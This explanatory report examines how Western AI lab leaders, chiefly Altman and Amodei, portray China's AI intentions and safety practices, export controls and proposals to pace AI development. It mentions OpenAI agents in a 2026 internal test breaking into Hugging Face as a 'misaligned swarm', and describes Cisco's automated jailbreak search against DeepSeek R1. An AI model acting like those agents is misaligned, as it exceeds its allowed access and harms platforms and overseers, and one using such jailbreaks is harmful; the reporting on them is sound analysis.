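# How Western AI lab leaders portray China's approach to AI safety

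## The speakers, and what Sam Altman's 2024 op-ed says about China

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems. Since 2023 the heads of the American companies have often talked about China in op-eds, essays, interviews and filings to the US government. Mostly they warn about what the Chinese government would do with a lead in AI and about its control over Chinese companies. Sometimes they also warn that those companies build AI carelessly. Officials in Washington listen to them. In September 2026, when the US and China discussed a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents, Curi (2026) expected the American approach to be "heavily informed by industry recommendations" (*Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*).

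Of these people, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have said the most. Altman is a cofounder and the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Amodei runs Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. The Chinese company mentioned most often below is DeepSeek, whose sudden rise in January 2025 alarmed American executives and politicians.

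Much of the argument is about how Chinese companies get the means to compete. Export controls are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, told Fortune (2025) that revoking the controls on Nvidia's AI chips would be a "huge victory" for China and DeepSeek. A company with fewer chips can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to SiliconANGLE, virtually all the major Chinese AI companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This affects safety because a developer cannot recall such a model, and a user with some skill can remove its refusals.

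### Three claims about China

When lab leaders warn about China, they usually make one or more of three claims. The first, *authoritarian use*, is that the Chinese government would use advanced AI to watch and control its own people and to coerce other countries. The second, *state control*, is that the government or the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) directs what Chinese AI companies do. The third, *neglect of safety*, is that Chinese companies do too little to make their models refuse dangerous requests, such as help with weapons, or to keep them under human control.

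State control, authoritarian use and neglect of safety are separate claims, and any one of them can be true while the others are false. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that in July 2026, during an internal test, AI agents from OpenAI, a private American company, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's safeguards failed, and no authoritarian government was involved. Conversely, a laboratory could take its orders from a ministry, test each model for months, secure it against misuse, and then hand it to the secret police. That laboratory would be under state control and would serve authoritarian ends, but it would not have neglected safety.

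The claims also point to different policies. People who fear authoritarian use have a reason to keep chips out of China, and better safety work in Chinese labs would do little to reassure them. If the fear is of a careless lab, there is reason to want that lab to have good safety methods, even if they come from a rival, because an AI that escapes control in China is a problem for other countries too. State control is both a risk and a possible safeguard, since a government that can order a company to hand over data can also order it to stop a training run.

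### What Altman argued in July 2024

On 25 July 2024 The Washington Post published Altman's op-ed "Who will control the future of AI?". It remains the best-known statement of the American companies' case and is short enough to analyze in detail.

Altman began with a choice between two futures. In one, the United States and its allies develop AI, spread its benefits and open access to it. In the other, nations or movements with different values "use AI to cement and expand their power". "There is no third option," Altman wrote, in a passage quoted at length in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024). Altman said that the United States was ahead but that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake it. As evidence of their ambition, Altman cited Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever wins the AI race will "become the ruler of the world" and China's stated aim of leading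 the world in AI by 2030.

Altman predicted that if such governments took the lead in AI, they would keep the scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves. He said they would also force companies in the US and elsewhere to hand over user data, find new ways of spying on their own citizens, and build "next-generation cyberweapons" to use against other countries (quoted in Axios, 2024).

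Altman then listed four things for the US to get right:

1. **Security.** AI companies, with government help, need better defences for their data centres, so that hackers cannot steal training data or model weights (the trained parameters).
2. **Infrastructure.** The US needs far more data centres and power plants. Altman compared them to the early fibre-optic and coaxial cables, which in his telling kept America at the centre of the digital revolution for decades.
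3. **Commercial diplomacy.** Washington should make clear how it will apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and which chips, training data and code may sit in data centres abroad.
4. **Global norms.** The world needs new institutions for setting rules on how to develop and deploy AI. Altman floated a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and another modelled on ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses. Business Insider also picked out a proposed fund that would pool money from countries committed to developing AI safely.

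In his discussion of global norms, Altman also wrote that setting them would require the US to engage with China and maintain a dialogue. Ma and the Axios reporters covered his call to beat China but left this out.

Of the three claims, Altman made the one about authoritarian use, firmly but on thin evidence. Beijing's target of leading the world by 2030 shows that it wants to lead, but is little evidence of what it would do afterwards, and Putin's remark is about Russia's view of the stakes. Altman's forecasts about user data and cyberweapons are plausible, but he gave no argument for them. He addressed state control only indirectly, by predicting that authoritarian governments would coerce *foreign* companies. He did not claim that Chinese labs neglect safety, for example by skipping tests or releasing dangerous models, so the op-ed is not a source for that claim.

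### Is there no third option?

The premise treats who leads in AI and what the leader does with the lead as one question, which leaves out other possible outcomes. An American company or government could win and keep the power for itself. Nobody might lead for long, since Altman himself said in February 2026 that Chinese companies were "near the frontier" in some areas, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026). Or an AI system could slip out of human control, in which case its developer's nationality would matter little.

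Diplomacy already under way also fit neither of Altman's futures. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 to direct government talks on AI, and by January 2024 officials expected the first meeting that spring, as The Diplomat (2024) reported. Altman's own list includes an AI body like the IAEA, which worked during the Cold War because both superpowers belonged to it. Such a body with China as a member looks a lot like a third option, which is hard to reconcile with his premise that there are only two.

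A narrower reading of the line holds up better. Somebody's models will be the most capable, and it matters whether courts, elections and a free press constrain the government that can commandeer them. Talks with Beijing do not change that. But this reading supports only the advice that the US should try to stay ahead. Most of the disagreement now is about how much the two countries can agree on in the meantime, which this reading leaves open.

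The record on that point is mixed. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reported that the official talks had lapsed for two years but rejected the prevailing assumption that cooperation is impossible. By September 2026 the two governments had said they would resume the talks. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argued for a modest version of cooperation, "AI safety in parallel". Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* went much further, calling for economic and scientific ties deep enough that each side can see what the other is doing without relying on treaties alone. Some of the resistance comes from Washington. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the US "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

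### The objection that the op-ed was weak on safety

The sharpest criticism of Altman's op-ed in 2024 had little to do with China. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for safety rules, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls but called these measures "insufficient". In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, he described the safety component as "vaporware" because, he argued, Altman had asked for no immediate regulation, only for investments that would help his business and a vague international body at some distant date. The group repeated the charge that October in *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024), saying that Altman's agenda contained no concrete safety proposals.

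That last version goes slightly too far, because stopping thieves from copying a model's weights is a concrete safety measure. But Green-Lowe was right on the main point, since nothing on Altman's list would have obliged OpenAI to test a model or hold one back. The omission is more striking because in May 2023 Altman had proposed to Congress an agency that would license the most powerful models and could withdraw the licence, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese business site's condensed account of an interview with POLITICO. His op-ed fourteen months later dropped the licence and focused instead on the rivalry with authoritarian states.

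GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* includes two other responses to the op-ed. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, pointed out that Altman ignored the climate impact of that electricity. She also noted that he worried about hackers stealing AI companies' training data but didn't mention the people she believes the companies stole it from. Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion".

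Altman has since moved closer to his critics' position. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had gone rogue, he told reporters on Capitol Hill that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026). OpenAI now asks Congress for mandatory national rules that tighten as models become more capable. The objection is therefore a fair criticism of the 2024 op-ed, but a weak one of OpenAI's current position.

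### Altman on China before and since

A year before the op-ed, Altman's tone on China was quite different. On 10 June 2023 he addressed a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence by video link. He said China has "some of the best AI talent in the world" and that solving alignment (getting advanced AI to pursue the aims its developers intend) "requires the best minds from around the world", as Zheng reported in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*. According to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*, Altman opened the session on AI safety, and a representative of Anthropic also spoke at the conference.

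Altman's op-ed in The Washington Post is strictly compatible with his earlier statement in Beijing, though the emphasis changed along with the audience. In Beijing he talked about what Chinese researchers could add to safety work, whereas the op-ed was about what the Chinese government would do with power.

Altman's view of China's strength has also changed. "I'm worried about China," he said in August 2025, in remarks published in The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating Chinas AI surge*. He doubted that export controls would work, since China might build its own chip factories or find workarounds, and he admitted that competition from DeepSeek and other Chinese open models had influenced OpenAI's decision to release its own open-weight model. By October 2026 he sounded more relaxed. According to Huxiu, he told POLITICO that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than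 anything a Chinese company had. He still thought that blocking hardware could not be a long-term solution, because model weights can be sent over networks.

Altman was still using the 2024 binary in the summer of 2026, and Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, called it central to his case. But his proposals had begun to change. In a Financial Times op-ed on 1 July 2026, he called for an international forum to set safety standards and argued that no single country should dominate AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the forum would still be "US-led" and would make the technology available to nations and companies that follow its rules.

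In September Altman went further, telling Fortune that Trump and Xi would deserve a joint Nobel Peace Prize if they could agree on shared standards and testing, and that a one-page document might be enough (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). He said each country fears that the other will reach superintelligence first, but "neither of us should be taking loss-of-control risk in the race". Oversight could fall to both governments or to an international body, which would also watch for one country pulling far ahead. This is effectively a third option. In 2024 Altman wanted to talk to China while a US-led coalition stayed ahead of it, whereas under this proposal China would help enforce the rules, including against the United States.

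Less than two weeks later, Altman again described two possible futures, this time to the UN Security Council. In one, power is concentrated and decisions are opaque. In the other, ABC News quoted him as saying, "AI works for people". He no longer contrasted democracies with authoritarian states. Stanciuc reported that he also opposed letting any single person, company or country force its worldview on everyone else by means of the strongest models. That principle applies to OpenAI and the United States as much as to China.

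By October, Altman was describing three paths in private. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported a staff meeting at which he discussed proposals for developing AI safely. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026) summarised them as an international regulator like the IAEA, a merger of the leading labs, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Altman preferred the regulator and rejected the single company. He also told staff that OpenAI could not risk giving up its competitive position while it waited for others to agree, and the competitor he meant was Anthropic. This fits Thorbecke's observation that American labs cite China as the reason they must race, while the fiercest pressure on them comes from one another.

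It is hard to tell how much of this is settled policy. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that costs humanity control of its future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make", which would have to include Chinese labs. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say who would check that labs kept to the limits or what would follow a breach, so Green-Lowe's complaint about vagueness still partly applies.

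Other lab heads frame the issue differently. In late July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). That danger could come from the United States as easily as from China. Amodei, who has argued since 2024 that a coalition of democracies must stay ahead of China, wants tighter chip controls, while Altman doubts that they work. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei asked governments to keep powerful chips "out of authoritarian hands", to stop industrial-scale distillation, and to require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Unlike the chip request, which rests on a fear of authoritarian use, the testing requirement would apply to any lab, American or Chinese.

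## Dario Amodei's case that democracies must stay ahead of China

Altman's position on China has shifted with time and audience. Amodei's has changed much less. He set it out in October 2024 in "Machines of Loving Grace", a long essay about the benefits of AI, and has defended it ever since, adding in September 2026 a proposal to slow AI down. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI will give whoever controls it decisive military and economic power.
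2. An authoritarian state would use that power to repress its own people and dominate other countries.
3. Advanced chips decide who gets powerful AI.
4. Democracies should therefore keep those chips from China and hold a lead over it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which can work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and says it might be only a year or two away. A state that had it while its rivals did not would have a great advantage. Whether weaker models give a state such an advantage is more debatable, though Amodei argued later in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had settled the question by exposing how much damage AI could do to banks and critical infrastructure.

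### The entente strategy

Most of "Machines of Loving Grace" is about medicine, poverty and economic growth, where Amodei expects AI to help almost by default. He sees no such tendency in politics. AI is useful to both sides of a conflict, and it makes surveillance and propaganda cheaper, which helps autocrats. He thinks democracy will gain the advantage only if democracies act to secure it.

Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition would use the resulting lead, even if temporary, to build military superiority (the "stick") and to offer other states a share in the benefits of powerful AI in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy (the "carrot"). He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the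 1950s programme under which the US shared civilian nuclear technology. As more states signed up, the remaining adversaries would grow isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had no serious rival.

So China could join the entente, but only after conceding. Amodei did not say in the essay who would judge whether a state was democratic enough to join, or what would happen to a member that no longer qualified.

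Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied the same month in "The Hopium Wars". He argued that the entente would start a "suicide race". An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but he thought everyone would lose this race, because nobody knows how to control an AI much smarter than people and the first country to build one would lose control of it. Tegmark wanted the US and China each to impose safety standards on their own companies, allowing AI that works as a controllable tool and forbidding AI that doesn't. He thought this would require little trust between the two governments, because neither wants AI to overthrow it.

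This challenges the first premise. If Tegmark is right, powerful AI won't give decisive power to anyone who builds it, so a lead of any length is worthless. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, found the same problem in Amodei's own writing. Amodei says AI may escape human control when he discusses safety, but treats it as an obedient tool of the state when he discusses China.

Amodei's answer is that AI is difficult but possible to control. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he accepted that AI might turn against its makers but rejected the view that this is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. He and Tegmark therefore disagree less about China than about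 whether a careful company, given more time, can make such a system safe, which nobody has shown. Amodei moved some way towards Tegmark after the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, writing that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. The break-in persuaded him that the leader should slow down, but not that racing was pointless.

### DeepSeek and the need for millions of chips

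The third premise was challenged in January 2025, after DeepSeek released models that performed close to the best American ones at what looked like a tiny fraction of the cost. Many commentators concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in his essay "On DeepSeek and Export Controls".

Amodei wrote that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls every year, and that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older at about the cost this trend predicted. Companies spend the savings on training better models, so the cost of training the most advanced ones keeps rising. He estimated that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips. A company might smuggle in that many,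 but a purchase worth tens of billions of dollars is hard to hide.

Amodei argued that the balance of power would depend on whether China could get millions of chips. If it could, the world would be *bipolar*, with both the US and China having powerful AI. He did not expect that world to stay balanced, because China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and already has the larger industrial base. If China could not get the chips, the world would be *unipolar*, at least for a while, with only the US and its allies having powerful AI. That temporary lead might become permanent, since AI can help build better AI. Amodei thought well-enforced export controls would determine which of the two worlds came about.

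Amodei did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, and described them as smart, curious people who wanted to make useful technology. His concern was that they were "beholden to an authoritarian government" with a record of human rights abuses and aggression abroad. Even if the researchers meant well, the state's control over them could let it put their work to authoritarian use. In a footnote, he added that he wanted to deny China military dominance, but not the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

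By May 2026 the US had far more computing power than China, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, put American models "at least several months ahead". One would expect a larger lead if chips decide the outcome. One explanation is that Chinese labs have learned to do more with less. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how a shortage of chips and capital pushed them towards algorithmic and engineering solutions.

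Anthropic's paper offers a different explanation, that Chinese companies get access to restricted chips despite the controls. Federal prosecutors had charged a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. According to the Financial Times, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the controls cover chip sales but not remote access. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when the paper came out. The paper also cites distillation as a cause.

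Anthropic argues that more efficient algorithms are no substitute for chips, because researchers find them by running experiments, which need chips. It answers another common worry, that controls will push China to make its own chips, by arguing that Beijing was already spending heavily on chipmaking before the controls existed. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

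The better evidence comes from Chinese executives. Several told interviewers or investors that a lack of chips was holding them back, and one called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". They have little reason to exaggerate, since such remarks encourage Washington to keep its export controls. Chips clearly matter, but it is harder to test whether they matter as much as Amodei claims. As long as the controls leak, anyone defending his claim can blame a small gap between American and Chinese models on poor enforcement.

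### What each side would do with a lead

*The Adolescence of Technology* contains Amodei's fullest statement of the second premise. He ranked the CCP first among those who might use AI to seize power, because China combines strong AI with a government that is "currently autocratic and operates a high-tech surveillance state". He denied any animus towards China and said its people were the most likely victims. He called selling chips to China senseless and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

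Dictators have always needed many people to watch, inform on and shoot others, and those people can refuse. Anthropic's May paper argues that AI could remove this limit on their power. It cites Xinjiang, where the security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications.

This is strong evidence of repression at home, but it gives less support to the conclusion that democracies must stay ahead, because a government does not need the world's best model to spy on its own citizens. A year-old model is enough, so an American lead of 12 or even 24 months would give people in Xinjiang little protection. The case for a lead rests on the other half of the premise, dominance abroad, for which the evidence is weaker. The paper reports that the Chinese military has bought DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks.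 This shows that the Chinese military is preparing to use AI, as the American military is.

Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accepted that the CCP uses AI for censorship and predictive policing, but argued that only the United States currently relies on AI for military dominance, with Anthropic's help. In June 2026 Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had played any part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

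Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* lists democracies and AI companies among the possible abusers of AI. It says that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Among other things, he would forbid mass surveillance of their own citizens. But a company cannot enforce that rule by itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. Anthropic could at least sue, which is a real difference from China. Still, the episode shows that keeping democracies ahead does not ensure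 that AI serves democracy.

### How long a lead, and what to spend it on

Amodei wants the US to lead China partly because a lead would allow time for safety work. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that opponents of AI regulation were "absolutely correct" to warn that China would jump ahead if the US slowed down. He also thought that if the two countries were evenly matched, they would be under too much pressure to be careful. He proposed export controls to address both problems. If the US was two years ahead, it might use six months of that lead to make its systems safe and still be in front. He offered this as a guess and added that "it may be futile".

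The May 2026 paper argued that the US and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they closed the leaks. In its good scenario, this lead gives democracies time to set the rules for AI. In its bad scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind, spread quickly through China's economy and army, and sell well in poorer countries because they are cheap.

Then, on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed actually spending the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he asked the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work could catch up. He called this "pacing" and gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. The plan has three steps:

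1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that others can check what they do. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

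In step two, Amodei wrote, democracies may slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. He said he agreed with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. In June, Bessent had called such a lead America's biggest risk on AI, according to Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. The 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July had not made slowing down conditional on a lead over China. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

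Amodei wrote that an extra "year or two" for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but the condition allows less time than that. His own company had put the American lead at several months. Using all of it would give the US perhaps half a year, and using a quarter of it, the ratio he gave ChinaTalk, would give only a month or two. The rest would have to come from a longer lead or from China slowing down as well.

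Bauschard disputes measuring a lead in time, as these calculations do. A country can be ahead on benchmarks, cyberattacks, robots, factories or energy, and no country need be ahead on all of them. The country with the best model might change from month to month without altering the balance of power. He argues that what matters is a specific gap, such as an attack that the other side cannot stop. He is right that the argument relies heavily on the word "lead" without examining what it means. Anthropic's paper does separate model quality from adoption at home and sales abroad, and it says that a country behind on model quality could win through the other two, but the pacing condition again relies on a single lead.

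How the American lead is measured affects how much the US could slow AI development for safety. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the main US advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that a few months' lead in research matters much less. As AI takes over more work, computing power can increasingly do the work of researchers and workers, so a country with nine times as much could slow down and still be stronger. On this view, the US could slow down much more than Amodei's condition suggests, as long as the export controls hold.

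Bauschard also thinks that a large lead could itself be dangerous. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or sabotage the projects before the advantage became permanent. Beijing could see the lead that reassures Washington as "a closing window". Anthropic's paper argues instead that an overwhelming advantage would deter aggression and that a close race is destabilising. Both could be true at different times. A lead may deter aggression once it exists, but the danger Bauschard describes comes earlier, while China can still act to prevent it. The paper's good scenario begins in 2028, after that period has passed safely.

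### Beijing's reply, and whether the lead gets in the way of a deal

China's foreign ministry responded to the essay on 14 September, two days after it appeared. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In the same newspaper, Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) argued that even the winner of an AI race could not escape AI's safety risks, a view similar to one Tegmark had expressed two years earlier.

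Amodei writes in his essay that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", but he also asks Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and preserve the American lead. Commentators have reasonably questioned how these aims fit together. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei wanted China's help while trying to slow it down (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society put it more neutrally in the Associated Press story that ABC News carried. If the US restricts China's chips and also wants its cooperation on safety, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

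Anthropic had answered four months earlier that talks on safety go best when the US has a large advantage. The paper offers little argument for this, but the idea is presumably that a weaker party has more reason to accept terms. However, a weaker party also has less reason to stop, because a joint slowdown freezes the gap. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not sign a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes that the US threaten to throttle China's AI development unless China agrees to a mutual deal. Controls used that way are a bargaining chip that the US must be willing to give up. Amodei treats them as fixed. Part 2, published in November, supports coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls" and repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

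Amodei's language may also do some harm. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat. The letter conceded that the study was about the public, not the leaders who decide whether to cooperate. Chinese officials have also heard harsher language from American politicians.

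Beijing's refusal may not last. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer attributes China's reaction to geopolitics and expects it may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Although Washington was still restricting chips, the two governments agreed later in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline does not weaken either side's competitive position, so China could accept it while behind. Slowing down together would require China to accept being behind for as long as the agreement lasted, and Amodei has not said what the US would offer in return.

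## Are Chinese AI companies state-controlled and careless about safety?

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, replied on 13 March 2025 to the White House science office's call for proposals for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025) called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He compared the risk of building on its models to the risk of relying on Huawei, and warned that the CCP could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. He also said the models help more readily with crime. Lehane thus claimed both state control and neglect of safety, but the evidence for the two claims is very different.

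### What "state-controlled" could mean

A state can own a company, direct its work, or have the legal power to force it to do particular things, and it often has some of these kinds of control without the others. For example, a government can own shares in a company and never interfere, or be able to demand data from a company it has no stake in.

On ownership, Lehane named no investor or subsidy. DeepSeek's main known backer at the time was the private hedge fund High-Flyer, whose cofounder Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 with the fund's money. *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) reports that local governments in China offer AI businesses funding and cheaper rent, so some public support for DeepSeek would be unsurprising, though cheaper rent doesn't give a city control of a lab. By October 2025, OpenAI was itself asking the US government for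 tax credits for AI data centres.

Lehane gave no example of officials directing DeepSeek's work either. Anthropic made a similar claim in May 2026, placing Chinese labs under the CCP's "jurisdiction and control". It also reported that the Chinese military buys DeepSeek's models, but buying a company's models is a weaker tie than controlling it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the US government also alleges military ties at other leading Chinese firms, and that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny them.

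The state's influence is much easier to see in what the models say about politics. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. This is consistent with the Chinese government regulating what chatbots may say, but it isn't evidence that officials choose DeepSeek's research projects.

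Lehane's strongest argument is that Chinese law can compel companies to help the state, although he named no law. The most likely one is the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The US government can also compel American companies, though they can at least sue. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its new model, Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. Lehane also claimed, without giving evidence, that DeepSeek already uses people's data "to train more capable systems for the CCP's use".

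### The app and the downloaded model

The privacy of DeepSeek's users depends on how they use it. DeepSeek's app sends what people type to the company's servers, and DeepSeek said in its early 2025 privacy policy that it stored user data in China. Lehane's warning is reasonable about the app. Italy had already blocked the app to protect users' data, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*.

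A person who downloads DeepSeek's model weights and runs them on a private machine does not have to send the company anything. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the benefits of open weights, because sensitive data can stay on the user's premises. Lehane had argued that users give up privacy and security partly because DeepSeek is "freely available". This is backwards for privacy, because the free download lets users avoid the Chinese servers.

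Running the model locally also has risks. To load R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, a user may have to let code from its repository run on the machine. The security company HiddenLayer examined the code in DeepSeek's official repository and found nothing overtly malicious, but warned that this could change at any time and might not hold for modified copies. Reading the code also can't rule out harmful behaviour trained into the weights, which is closer to the manipulation that Lehane feared. His concern about critical infrastructure therefore still applies on a private machine, as a possibility that a careful buyer should test for.

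OpenAI did not repeat the description in its next submission to the science office, dated 27 October 2025, and did not mention DeepSeek at all (Lehane, 2025). It presented China mainly as a rival in energy and manufacturing that had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the US. OpenAI offered no further support for the March claim, but the omission wasn't a retraction, since the October document was mostly about electricity and regulation.

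### The Cisco test

On safety, Lehane claimed that DeepSeek's models "more willingly generate how-to's" for crimes such as identity fraud and intellectual property theft. He attributed this to the CCP's attitude to American intellectual property. The only outside source he linked when discussing DeepSeek was a Cisco blog post about a test of R1.

Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests. For each prompt, they ran an algorithm that searched for a *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request so that the model answers when it should refuse. The algorithm found a jailbreak for all 50 prompts when tested on R1.

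Results for American models varied widely. OpenAI's o1-preview failed on 26% of the prompts, as Futurism reported, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 36%, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. But OpenAI's GPT-4o failed on 86% and Meta's Llama 3.1 on 96%. Of the 50 prompts, R1 failed on only two more than Llama 3.1, while GPT-4o failed on 30 more than o1-preview.

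Cisco's test supports the claim that R1 had much weaker misuse safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests) than the best American models of early 2025. It doesn't support a general division between American and Chinese models. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The researchers didn't measure privacy or how useful the answers would be to a criminal, and the test has no bearing on the CCP's view of intellectual property.

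### Anthropic's figures

In February 2025 Amodei said a DeepSeek model had done worse than any other on Anthropic's bioweapons test, but he didn't give figures or say which version he meant. The following month, Anthropic told the White House that R1 answered most questions about turning biology into weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious. In written testimony to a House committee that June, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark made the broader claim that systems from companies like DeepSeek had "the same risks, but without the interventions" that Anthropic and others use (Clark, 2025). These are a competitor's accounts of its own tests, and they are harder to check than Cisco's.

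Anthropic's May 2026 paper relies on more specific evidence. It says that as of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. These figures cover only published results, so they don't distinguish labs that test privately from labs that don't test. Anthropic also gives no matching count for American labs. Secrecy is still a fair complaint by itself, because outsiders can't check unpublished tests.

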